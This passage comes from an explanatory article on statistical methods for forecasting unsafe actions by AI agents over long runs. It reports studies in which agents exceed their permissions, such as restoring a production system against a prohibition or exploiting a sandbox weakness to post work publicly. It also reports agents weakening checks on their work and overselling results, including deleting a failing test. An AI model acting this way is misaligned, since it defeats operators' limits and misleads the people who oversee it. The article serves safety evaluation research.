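Even the 39% depends on the hazard staying constant. The 0.05% is an average over 20 steps, so if all the risk fell on step 12, the hazard there could be as high as 1%. The tests provide no evidence about the hazard after step 20.

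Six clean runs of 1,000 steps contain the same 6,000 steps and would also give an upper bound of 39% for a 1,000-step run, but without any assumption about how the hazard changes. To bring the bound down to 1%, a tester needs about 300 clean 1,000-step runs, or about 15,000 clean short runs and the assumption that the hazard is constant.

Steps in the same run share a history, so their outcomes may depend on one another, and the 6,000 steps shouldn't be counted as 6,000 separate tests. Outcomes can also be related across runs that repeat the same scenario. If the 300 runs were 30 repeats of each of ten randomly chosen scenarios, the agent might leak every time in as many as 26% of all scenarios, and the test would still have a 5% chance of including none of them.

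### Forty failures and a dangerous task

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what can be inferred about a dangerous multi-stage task, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, when no test has recorded a success. The event is completing the whole task. Testers divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one, and let it try a few times.

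In one example, the agent fails all ten tries at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If it keeps each milestone it has passed, it could make 10.

Forty failures with no successes are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is 0.006%. An agent that loses its progress when it fails needs such a streak, which could start at 166 places in a series of 169 attempts, so its chance of getting one is about 1% (166 × 0.006%). An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and its chance of getting them is 0.8% after ten attempts and 1.2% after eleven.

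Both answers assume that the agent's chance of success in deployment never exceeds the chance measured from the prepared states, whatever has happened earlier. Limiting the average chance is not enough. If a weakness in the surrounding system exists in 8.8% of deployments and makes every attempt succeed there, the average success rate at each milestone can still be 8.8%, but the agent completes all four milestones in four attempts in 8.8% of deployments instead of 0.006%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the milestone tests do not check this assumption.

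### Counting responses until a toxic one

A single bound for all cases wastes information if the risk differs between them. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, calculate a separate bound for each prompt given to a language model. A step is one fresh response to the prompt, and the event is the first response that an automatic classifier labels unsafe. The number of that response is the survival time, which they call the *time-to-unsafe-sampling*, T. Testers seldom observe T. If a prompt produces an unsafe response once in a million tries, ten responses will almost certainly all be safe, and the record is censored at 10.

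Davidov and colleagues look for a lower bound L on T instead of estimating T itself. They choose L so that T is at least L for 90% of new prompts. Suppose the responses to a prompt are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. The highest 90% bound for that prompt is 106, because the probability that the first 105 responses are all safe is 0.999^105, or about 90%.

Because the true probability of an unsafe response to a new prompt is unknown, the researchers train a model to predict it from the prompt's text, using 500 sampled responses to each of many training prompts. They then use the constant-hazard formula to convert the predicted probability into a candidate bound at any chosen level. At the 10% level, for example, the candidate is the largest response number for which the predicted chance of an earlier unsafe response is at most 10%.

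These predictions may be badly wrong. The researchers therefore draw real responses to a separate set of *calibration* prompts and estimate how often the first unsafe response comes before the candidate bound, which they call *miscoverage*. They then choose the highest level for which the estimated miscoverage rate is at most 10% at that level and every lower one. If the model is too optimistic, the chosen level might be 4% instead of 10%, which lowers every bound. Finding the bound for a new prompt then takes one prediction and no further responses.

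### Spending a limited number of responses

Checking a candidate bound of 400 can take almost 400 responses. If the tester stops after 50 safe ones, they can't tell whether the bound would have held. So for each calibration prompt, Davidov and colleagues draw as many responses as the check could need with probability π, stopping early if one is unsafe. Otherwise they draw none.

Prompts with high candidate bounds cost more to check, so they get a lower π and turn up less often in the results. To correct for this, each miss gets a weight of 1/π:

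estimated miss rate = (1/n) × (sum of 1/π over all observed misses)

Here n is the number of calibration prompts, including those with no responses. A miss on a prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts as four. The estimate is right on average because the testers set every π themselves, whereas researchers in a medical study have to work out why patients dropped out. The testers can base π on the prompt, but they can't change the limit after seeing the responses. Stopping work on a prompt because its answers look increasingly risky would bias the result, much like using a monitor that halts suspicious runs.

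Large weights make the estimate noisy, since a single miss can change it a lot. The method chooses the values of π that give the lowest average weight for a given average number of responses. Each π is proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses its prompt needs, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose two prompts need 100 and 400 responses and the tester can generate 150 in total on average. Using an average of 75 on each prompt means selecting them with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.19, for an average weight of 3.3. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 give the lowest average weight, 3, and use an average of 50 responses on the first prompt and 100 on the second.

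The tester also caps the number of responses drawn for any prompt at M. The largest weight is then at most M divided by the average budget per prompt (or 1, if that is greater), and no bound can exceed M.

### What the 90% guarantee covers

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to build the bounds,

share of new prompts with T ≥ L is at least 1 − α − √((2γ² + 5)/n × ln(1/δ))

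α is the target miss rate, here 10%, and γ is the largest possible weight. The square root is an allowance for having only n calibration prompts. Their main experiment used about 19,900 of them and a γ of 2, so at 95% confidence the allowance is 4.4 percentage points. The guaranteed coverage is therefore 85.6%, although the method aims for 90%. With a γ of 10 and the same prompts, the allowance would be 17.6 points.

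The allowance becomes a serious problem when the tolerable miss rate is small. A tester who aimed for 99% coverage with the same data would be guaranteed only 94.6%. Shrinking the allowance to half a percentage point would take about 1.6 million calibration prompts. The theorem covers the worst case, so actual coverage may well be closer to the target, but the evidence for that would come from experiments rather than the theorem.

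The guarantee applies to a new prompt drawn at random from the same source as the calibration prompts, not to each prompt separately. If 5% of prompts are very dangerous, the bound could fail for every one of them and still hold for 90% of all prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn against expecting 90% coverage among prompts selected for their especially high bounds.

They also suggest using the bounds to set usage limits. An operator who sets a limit using an accurate 90% bound should expect about one prompt in ten to produce an unsafe response before the limit. That rate may be acceptable if the unsafe response is rude language, but not if it leaks customer records.

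### Toxic sentence endings

The main experiment used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences compiled to measure toxicity. The first half of each sentence was the prompt, and the model wrote an ending. Since the experiment needed about 30 million responses, Davidov and colleagues chose a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The Detoxify classifier scored each ending for toxicity, and any ending that scored above 0.5 counted as unsafe. Half of the sentences went to training, a tenth to validation, and a fifth each to calibration and testing.

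The average budget ranged from 10 to 1,200 responses per calibration prompt, with five repetitions at each level. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget and varied little between repetitions. The model's raw predictions had coverage above 90%, so their bounds were lower than necessary. A simpler scheme, which set random limits regardless of the prompt, gave invalid bounds at small budgets, and its results varied much more.

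The researchers plot the average bounds without listing them, but the highest possible bound follows from their settings. With a γ of 2, M is twice the average budget, so no bound could exceed 20 responses at the smallest budget or 2,400 at the largest. For a prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe response, the ideal 90% bound is about 105,000. The method could give such a prompt a valid bound, but even with an average budget of 1,200 responses per prompt, the bound would be far too low to distinguish the prompt from one forty times as risky. Training used nearly 25 million more responses.

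Davidov and colleagues tested the method on rarer events in a simulation with known probabilities. Of 100,000 artificial prompts, 90% had an unsafe probability between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and the rest between one in a million and one in 100,000. This time the raw predictions were too optimistic and fell short of the 90% coverage target, while the calibrated bounds stayed close to it. They report that the bounds approached the size of the ideal ones as the budget grew. A higher maximum weight raised the bounds but made coverage less stable.

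In the experiment with real sentences, a response counted as unsafe if the Detoxify classifier flagged it, and no human labels were available to check the classifier. T is therefore the time until Detoxify first flags a response. If Detoxify misses a subtle insult, T could be much later than the first response that a person would find offensive.

### From responses to steps

Fresh responses to one prompt can be independent, but each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier steps. The guarantee still applies because the theorem allows any dependence between the responses to a single prompt. It requires only that the prompts be independent draws from one source. A tester can therefore replace each prompt with a task and its responses with the steps of one run, so that T becomes the step of the first unsafe action. A run that finishes its task safely has no such step, so its bound holds.

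The predictions transfer less well. The constant-hazard formula is a reasonable way to turn an unsafe probability into a bound of any length for fresh responses, but it may be badly wrong for steps. Calibration would still correct the overall miss rate, but if the model predicts poorly which tasks become dangerous and when, its bounds would be too low to be much use.

The method also cannot give a bound longer than the calibration runs. If every run stops at step 20, the bound cannot exceed 20 steps, and a bound of 1,000 steps requires letting at least some runs continue that far. The calibration tasks must also be the kind that the agent will do in deployment. If the method were calibrated on short tasks and applied to long ones, the guarantee would not hold, because even the first 20 steps may carry a different risk in a longer task.

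*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) applies a related method to agents' steps, but its event is success. Before each task, the method gives an *upper* bound on how many interactions the agent will need to complete it. The bounds adjust as tasks arrive one after another and results come in. In the basic version of the update, with a 90% target, a miss moves the setting that controls the bounds nine times as far as a correct bound moves it back, so the movements balance when one bound in ten misses.

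Some runs stop too early to show whether the bound was right. An organisation can continue a random selection of them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and weight each result by one over that run's chance of selection. For the runs it doesn't continue, it uses a predicted chance that the bound was wrong, then corrects for errors in those predictions using the runs it did continue.

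Maor Lotan and colleagues tested this on records of coding agents fixing software problems, on searches for medical documents, and on an agent helping another model follow instructions. Coverage was close to 90% in the coding and search tests, and the bounds were tighter than those from a simpler correction for censoring. The guarantee no longer depends on tasks coming from a fixed mix, which suits a deployment where the work keeps changing. It again includes an allowance for limited data. But it covers only the average over the whole stream, so an agent could still do badly on one type of task throughout.

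Maor Lotan and colleagues say that the same framework could describe the time to an unsafe action. The difficulty is that it would have few misses to learn from. A miss is an unsafe action that occurs before the framework's lower bound on that time. With a 90% target, the bound would keep rising until about one task in ten had a miss, or until it reached the longest run the budget allowed. A safety team would probably want a miss rate nearer to one in 1,000. Even if the bounds already had that rate and the team checked every run, a stream of 1,000 independent tasks would contain no misses 37% of the time.

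## The same scenarios at two lengths: how short tests misjudge long runs

Running the same scenarios with a low turn limit and a high one shows how much risk a short test misses. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten. The agents worked on office tasks in simulated software. In each turn, a simulated user sends a message and the agent answers with one tool call or a final reply. The event is a breach of the scenario's safety boundary, and GPT-5.4 judges from the full record whether it happened.

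In one scenario, the agent helps a city close building permits. A summary lists all inspections as passed, but in the original records the fire-safety inspection is still pending. At turn 1 the agent checks the records. At turn 2 it writes a note reporting no discrepancy, and at turn 3, under pressure from the user, it closes the permit. A test that stopped after two turns would have counted this run as safe.

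### Four turns and ten

Jia and colleagues tested five models: GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. They included extra scenarios for two of their 16 risk types because they expected those two to depend most on length. In long-horizon instability, the agent skips consistency checks after errors have built up over several steps. In objective drift, it gradually replaces the original goal with another. The forecasts in the table come from applying the constant-hazard formula to the four-turn results.

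| Risk type | Scenarios | Unsafe, limit of 4 turns | Constant-hazard forecast for 10 turns | Unsafe, limit of 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 62.9% | 92% | 80.0% |
| Objective drift | 35 | 62.9% | 92% | 62.9% |
| The other 14 types | 110 | 30.9% | 60% | 35.5% |
| All | 180 | 43.3% | 76% | 49.4% |

The short test understated the risk of the longer runs, but the formula overstated it by much more. Across all 180 scenarios, assuming that the risk stays at its four-turn level gives an error of 6 points, compared with 26 for the formula.

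Jia and colleagues tested the differences with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the pairs whose two results disagree. If the limit made no difference, a disagreement would be equally likely in either direction. Their p-value of 0.035 for all scenarios is possible only if 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe at the higher limit and six went the other way. Continuing the same run could not have undone an unsafe action, so the ten-turn runs must have started from scratch. Some of the 17 changes are therefore probably due to chance too, and the net increase of 11 is a better measure of the effect of length.

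That increase of 6.1 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 11 points, far below the 32-point increase that the constant-hazard formula predicts. The evidence against a constant hazard is weaker for long-horizon instability. All six changes were towards unsafe, but with 35 scenarios the true four-turn rate could be as low as 47%, and a constant hazard would then produce the observed 80% at ten turns.

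The judge also adds uncertainty. In a separate check on 160 four-turn runs, two people reading the same record agreed 80% of the time on whether it was unsafe, and individual readers agreed with GPT-5.4 78% of the time. A longer record also gives the judge more places to find a breach, whether or not one happened.

### Why so few extra runs failed

The turn limits are maximums, and a final reply is a competing event that ends a run early. The published results don't include how many turns each run used. If most agents finished by turn 5, raising the limit to 10 gave them little extra exposure. A constant hazard would fit the overall result if the higher limit lengthened the average run by only about a fifth.

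Differences between scenarios are another possible reason. Suppose half of the scenario-model pairs have a 40% hazard per turn and the other half have none. Almost all the vulnerable runs would fail early, so 44% of runs would be unsafe by turn 4 and 50% by turn 10, which is close to the overall results.

Jia and colleagues provide a way to check this. They dated the earliest unsafe behaviour in 170 unsafe runs covering the 12 models in their main, four-turn test, and 93 of those runs (54.7%) went wrong within the first two turns. A constant hazard would give almost the same figure, 58%, given that 47.1% of runs in the main test were unsafe, so the result doesn't suggest that risk is concentrated at the start. The half-vulnerable mix would give 74%. Fixed differences between scenarios are therefore probably not the whole explanation, although the 170 runs are a rough guide because they include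 50 from Llama 3.3 70B and only two from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The timing also varied with the kind of failure. All six cases of unauthorised decision-making began in the first two turns. The four failures to obey a stop signal and the five dangerous actions, such as destructive commands, all began later, so a two-turn test would have missed all nine.

The simulated user makes the results hard to apply to ordinary work. GPT-5.4 plays this user as an attacker who adapts to the agent's last action. If the agent only checks a record or pauses, the attacker urges it to go ahead. Each extra turn is therefore another attempt at persuasion, and the hazard describes an agent under constant pressure. An agent that spends ten turns editing a document for a patient colleague might face a much lower hazard. On the other hand, a run of hundreds of steps may expose an agent to large files, crowded context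 or forgotten instructions, which six more turns with the attacker don't add.

### Three agents with the same short test

Two lengths still give more information than one. The three agents in this table all have an unsafe action in 2% of 20-step runs.

| Agent | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hazard at every step | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| All the risk in 2% of runs, which fail early | 2% | 2% | 2% |
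| Rising hazard (Weibull, k = 1.5) | 2% | 47% | over 99% |

A tester who records only whether each 20-step run was unsafe cannot tell these agents apart, no matter how many runs they do. The timing of the first unsafe act within the 20 steps would give some evidence, but at a 2% risk per run, only about 20 of 1,000 runs would contain one. At 200 steps, about 50 runs of each agent are usually enough to tell any two of them apart.

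The third agent's hazard is only about seven times as high at step 1,000 as at step 20, but its risk of acting unsafely at least once in the run approaches 100% because hundreds of steps have the higher hazard.

If the risk over n₁ steps is r₁ and the risk over n₂ steps is r₂, the Weibull shape that passes through both results is

k = ln[ln(1 − r₂) / ln(1 − r₁)] / ln(n₂/n₁)

For the third agent, the ratio of the two inner logarithms is 31.6 and the ratio of lengths is 10, which gives k = 1.5. The same calculation for the scenarios of Jia and colleagues gives about 0.5 for long-horizon instability and 0.2 for the other 14 types. These values describe how fast the run risk grew when the limit changed. They don't estimate how the hazard changed within a run, because early endings and survivor selection both lower them.

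### What only a long run reaches

A curve fitted to short runs cannot account for a danger that starts later. One such danger comes from *compaction*, in which an agent's software replaces old messages with a summary when the history grows too long for the model's context. The summary usually keeps the goal and the progress so far, but it may leave out what the agent must not do.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested how much this matters. Their event, loss of control, is an unauthorised action that takes effect in the simulated environment, so blocked attempts don't count. They varied three things independently:

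- whether the task was urgent;
- whether compaction removed the operator's limits from the agent's context;
- whether the environment offered a tool that could break those limits.

Every task was legitimate and had a permitted way to proceed. Five models each attempted six kinds of task under eight combinations of conditions, with five repetitions of each, for 1,200 runs in total.

No run lost control when there was no tool for doing so. When the tool was available, 9.3% of runs lost control with the limits still in context, and 55% did once the limits were gone. Urgency had a smaller effect. In runs with the tool but without the limits, it raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, though the rate fell slightly for one of the five models.

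Ying and colleagues then used ten new kinds of task, all urgent and with an unsafe tool available. Without the limits, 62% of 250 runs lost control. When the researchers repeated these runs with the limits in place, none did. A last experiment separated the effect of losing the limits from the effect of compaction itself. On four of the ten tasks, 87% of runs lost control after a summary that left out the limits, compared with none of 100 runs after a summary that kept them.

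The 87% comes from the previous experiment's runs on the four tasks with the highest rates, so 62% is the better figure for the ten tasks as a group. Keeping the limits in view also does not fully prevent violations, since 28 of 300 runs in the first experiment broke them anyway.

In one task, a small difference in the summary's text changes what the agent does. The operator asks the agent to plan how to restore an earlier version of a failed production system, forbids it to carry out the plan, and tells it to wait for the release owner if a trial run fails. The trial run fails at turn 2, and compaction follows. The model hy4-preview restores the old version itself at turn 3 when the summary gives only the goal, the failed trial and the available target, but asks the release owner for permission when the summary also repeats the prohibition.

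This run lasts only three turns, but it reproduces one feature of a late state because Ying and colleagues forced the agent's software to compact the context after a fixed turn. In normal use, an agent might work for hundreds of steps before the first compaction, and a 20-step test would never get that far.

They did not measure how often real compaction drops a limit, because they wrote the summaries to keep or omit it. That frequency matters as much as the 62%. If each compaction had a 5% chance of losing the limits for good, about 40% of runs with ten compactions would lose them. If the software always copied the limits into the new context, the figure would be zero. In the contamination model, too, a run first enters a more dangerous state and may fail later.

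Agents can also lose track of instructions during long runs, even when those instructions are still in their context. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember kept the new model aligned for longer.

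Short tests can also miss risks that come from a model's persistence. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox that blocked outside access, found one, and posted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up on the submission. A test that ended after half an hour would have shown no leak from any of these models.

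### Risk per run and risk per opportunity

A long task also contains more moments when something can go wrong. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, studied robots in simulated kitchens and measured both the share of runs with a violation and the number of violations per opportunity. An opportunity arises when a safety rule comes into force, and the event is a violation of that rule. For example, a robot that picks up a bottle must hold it steadily until releasing it. Other rules cover collisions, spills and touching clean dishes after raw food.

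In RoboCasa365, a set of 50 household tasks, robot-control models committed at least one violation in an average of 12% of runs on the simplest tasks and 60% on the longest. Violations per opportunity rose from about 0.03 to 0.075 between the same groups. The risk per run was five times as high on the longest tasks, partly because the rate per opportunity was about two and a half times as high and partly because there were more opportunities.

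The rate per opportunity counts repeat violations, so it is not a hazard of the first violation. Runs that broke the collision rule did so between three and five times on average, and the repeats raised the rate without making any more runs unsafe.

Training gives a clearer example of violations falling while the rate per opportunity barely changes. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of GR00T N1.5 that differed only in their training. The share of tasks completed rose from 17.8% for the weakest version to 54.7% for the strongest, and violations fell by 26%. Opportunities also fell by 26%, because the stronger version made fewer clumsy retries, and the rate stayed between 0.049 and 0.055 violations per opportunity for all three.

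The strongest version causes fewer violations in a day of work, which a tester would miss by reporting only the rate per opportunity. Reporting only violations per run would wrongly suggest that this version also handles risky moments more safely.

The comparison between simple and long tasks does not isolate the effect of length, because the two groups contain different tasks and the long ones involve more food handling, storage and moving parts. The comparison therefore depends on the prefix assumption, that the start of a long task is as hard as the same part of a short one. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the length limit, but their longest runs had ten turns.

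### How long real sessions last

A test of ten turns with one action each is far shorter than a normal coding agent session. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agree to publish their logs. The sessions contain 2 million tool calls, an average of about 110 per session. Developers send about 13 messages per session, so each message leads to nearly nine calls on average. Only one message in a thousand keeps the agent busy for almost an hour or longer, but short tests represent these long stretches of unsupervised work worst.

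The best data on misbehaviour in such sessions come from the research organisation Transluce. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. The two events were overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, in which it weakens checks on its work without permission. One agent oversold its work by deleting a failing test and then reporting the tests as converted. A case of either event counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

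Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Session length is only one possible reason for this gap, since the users, code and choice of models also differed.

An earlier release of *SWE-chat*, closer in size to the set that Zhang used, averaged about 60 tool calls per session. If a 1.9% risk were spread evenly over 60 calls, the hazard would be about 0.03% per call. Severe monitor evasion would then occur in about one in 300 ten-call tests and 27% of 1,000-call sessions. The last figure is unreliable because it assumes a constant hazard, and the published rates are for whole sessions of many different lengths.

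The logs could support a better estimate than a single rate: a hazard curve from real work. Transluce gives each session one verdict based on its worst moment, but for overselling it also asks the judge to note the block of the log where the misleading claim occurred. Researchers could use these notes to find the first such claim in each session, count the calls before it, and treat sessions with no such claim as censored or completed.

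They would also need to account for sessions that resemble each other. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines SWE-chat with a second collection, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, or about 13 sessions per repository. Sessions in the same repository share code, instructions and often a user. Treating all 20,574 as independent tests would make the estimates look more precise than they are.

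Average session length is a poor basis for a forecast even if the hazard is constant. Suppose the hazard is 0.001 per step, 90% of sessions last 20 steps and 10% last 1,000. Calculating the risk from the average length of 118 steps gives 11.1% per session, but the correct average is 8.1%. The long sessions account for 78% of the unsafe ones. A test using only 20-step sessions would show a risk of 2.0%.

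Similarly, OpenAI concluded from its own experience that an evaluation should reflect the range of run lengths in real use. But its account gives no rates of misbehaviour at different lengths, so it doesn't show how quickly the risk grew.

### Designing a test for long runs

A tester who wants to forecast the risk over 1,000 steps needs results at several shorter lengths, such as 20, 60 and 200 steps. Separate runs for each length are not strictly necessary, because a 200-step run also shows what happened by steps 20 and 60 if its log records the step of the first unsafe action. Each log should also record how many steps the run used and why it ended. That information would have settled the main uncertainty in the comparison by Jia and colleagues.

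Some runs with an actual 20-step limit are still useful as a check. If agents behave differently in these runs than in the first 20 steps of longer runs, the limit itself affects their behavior, a possibility Bouke raises.

The tasks must also contain enough work for a long run, because a 20-step task still ends after 20 steps when the limit is 1,000. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a test of long coding sessions, lengthens its tasks with a simulated user who inspects the agent's work and asks for changes. Runs average about seven user messages, and one of the longest had 27 messages and more than 1,000 agent steps.

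Testers should run each scenario several times at each length. Jia and colleagues ran each of their 180 scenarios once per limit, and the six that went from unsafe to safe show that a single run can mislead. With four or five runs per scenario, testers can see whether a 40% risk means every scenario fails two times in five or two scenarios in five always fail.

#### Starting from late states

Tests that start late in a run take fewer steps than full-length ones. A tester can save the context, files and software state of runs that have had no unsafe action by step 200, pick some of them at random, and continue each one to step 400. If 5% of runs have a first unsafe action by step 200 and 10% of the continued runs have one by step 400, the risk over 400 steps is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. This is the exact rule for run risk, applied to blocks of steps instead of single steps. If some runs finish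 before step 200, the 10% applies only to those still going. Continuing each saved run several times would show whether the danger comes from the saved state or from chance.

OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, adding new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were of low severity. Replays like these are a good test of a safeguard, but they can't show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary runs, because OpenAI chose situations in which it already had. OpenAI also notes that a rerun may not repeat the original behaviour, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect.

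To estimate how much a rare but dangerous state adds to the risk of a long run, a tester needs to know the share of runs that reach it without an earlier unsafe action, and the risk from then on. Suppose an agent that has lost its limits has a 62% chance of taking an unauthorised action, as in the ten tasks of Ying and colleagues. If 10% of long runs reach that state without an earlier unsafe action, it adds 6.2 percentage points to the run risk, and if 1% do, it adds about 0.6. The tester can measure the 62% quickly by starting runs in that state, but needs ordinary long runs to measure how many reach it.

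#### Predicting a longer length

A fitted curve can match the results at every tested length and still be wrong about the next longer one. The tester can check it by publishing a forecast for the longest length, based only on the shorter runs, before running any tests at that length. For the three agents in the table, 50 runs of 1,000 steps would be enough to distinguish a risk of 64% from 2% or 99%.

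The comparison by Jia and colleagues could be extended to a limit of 40 turns. From the four-turn result, the constant-hazard formula predicts that over 99% of runs would be unsafe at that limit. A Weibull curve through the results at both original limits predicts 59%, and the mix in which half of the pairings carry no risk predicts 50%. About 200 runs at the new limit would usually be enough to tell the last two forecasts apart.

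This method works only if the agent takes some unsafe actions. If it takes none at 20, 60 or 200 steps, the tester has no curve to extend and can only calculate zero-event bounds. Starting from late states can help here too, because an action that almost never happens early in a run may be common after the agent has lost its instructions.
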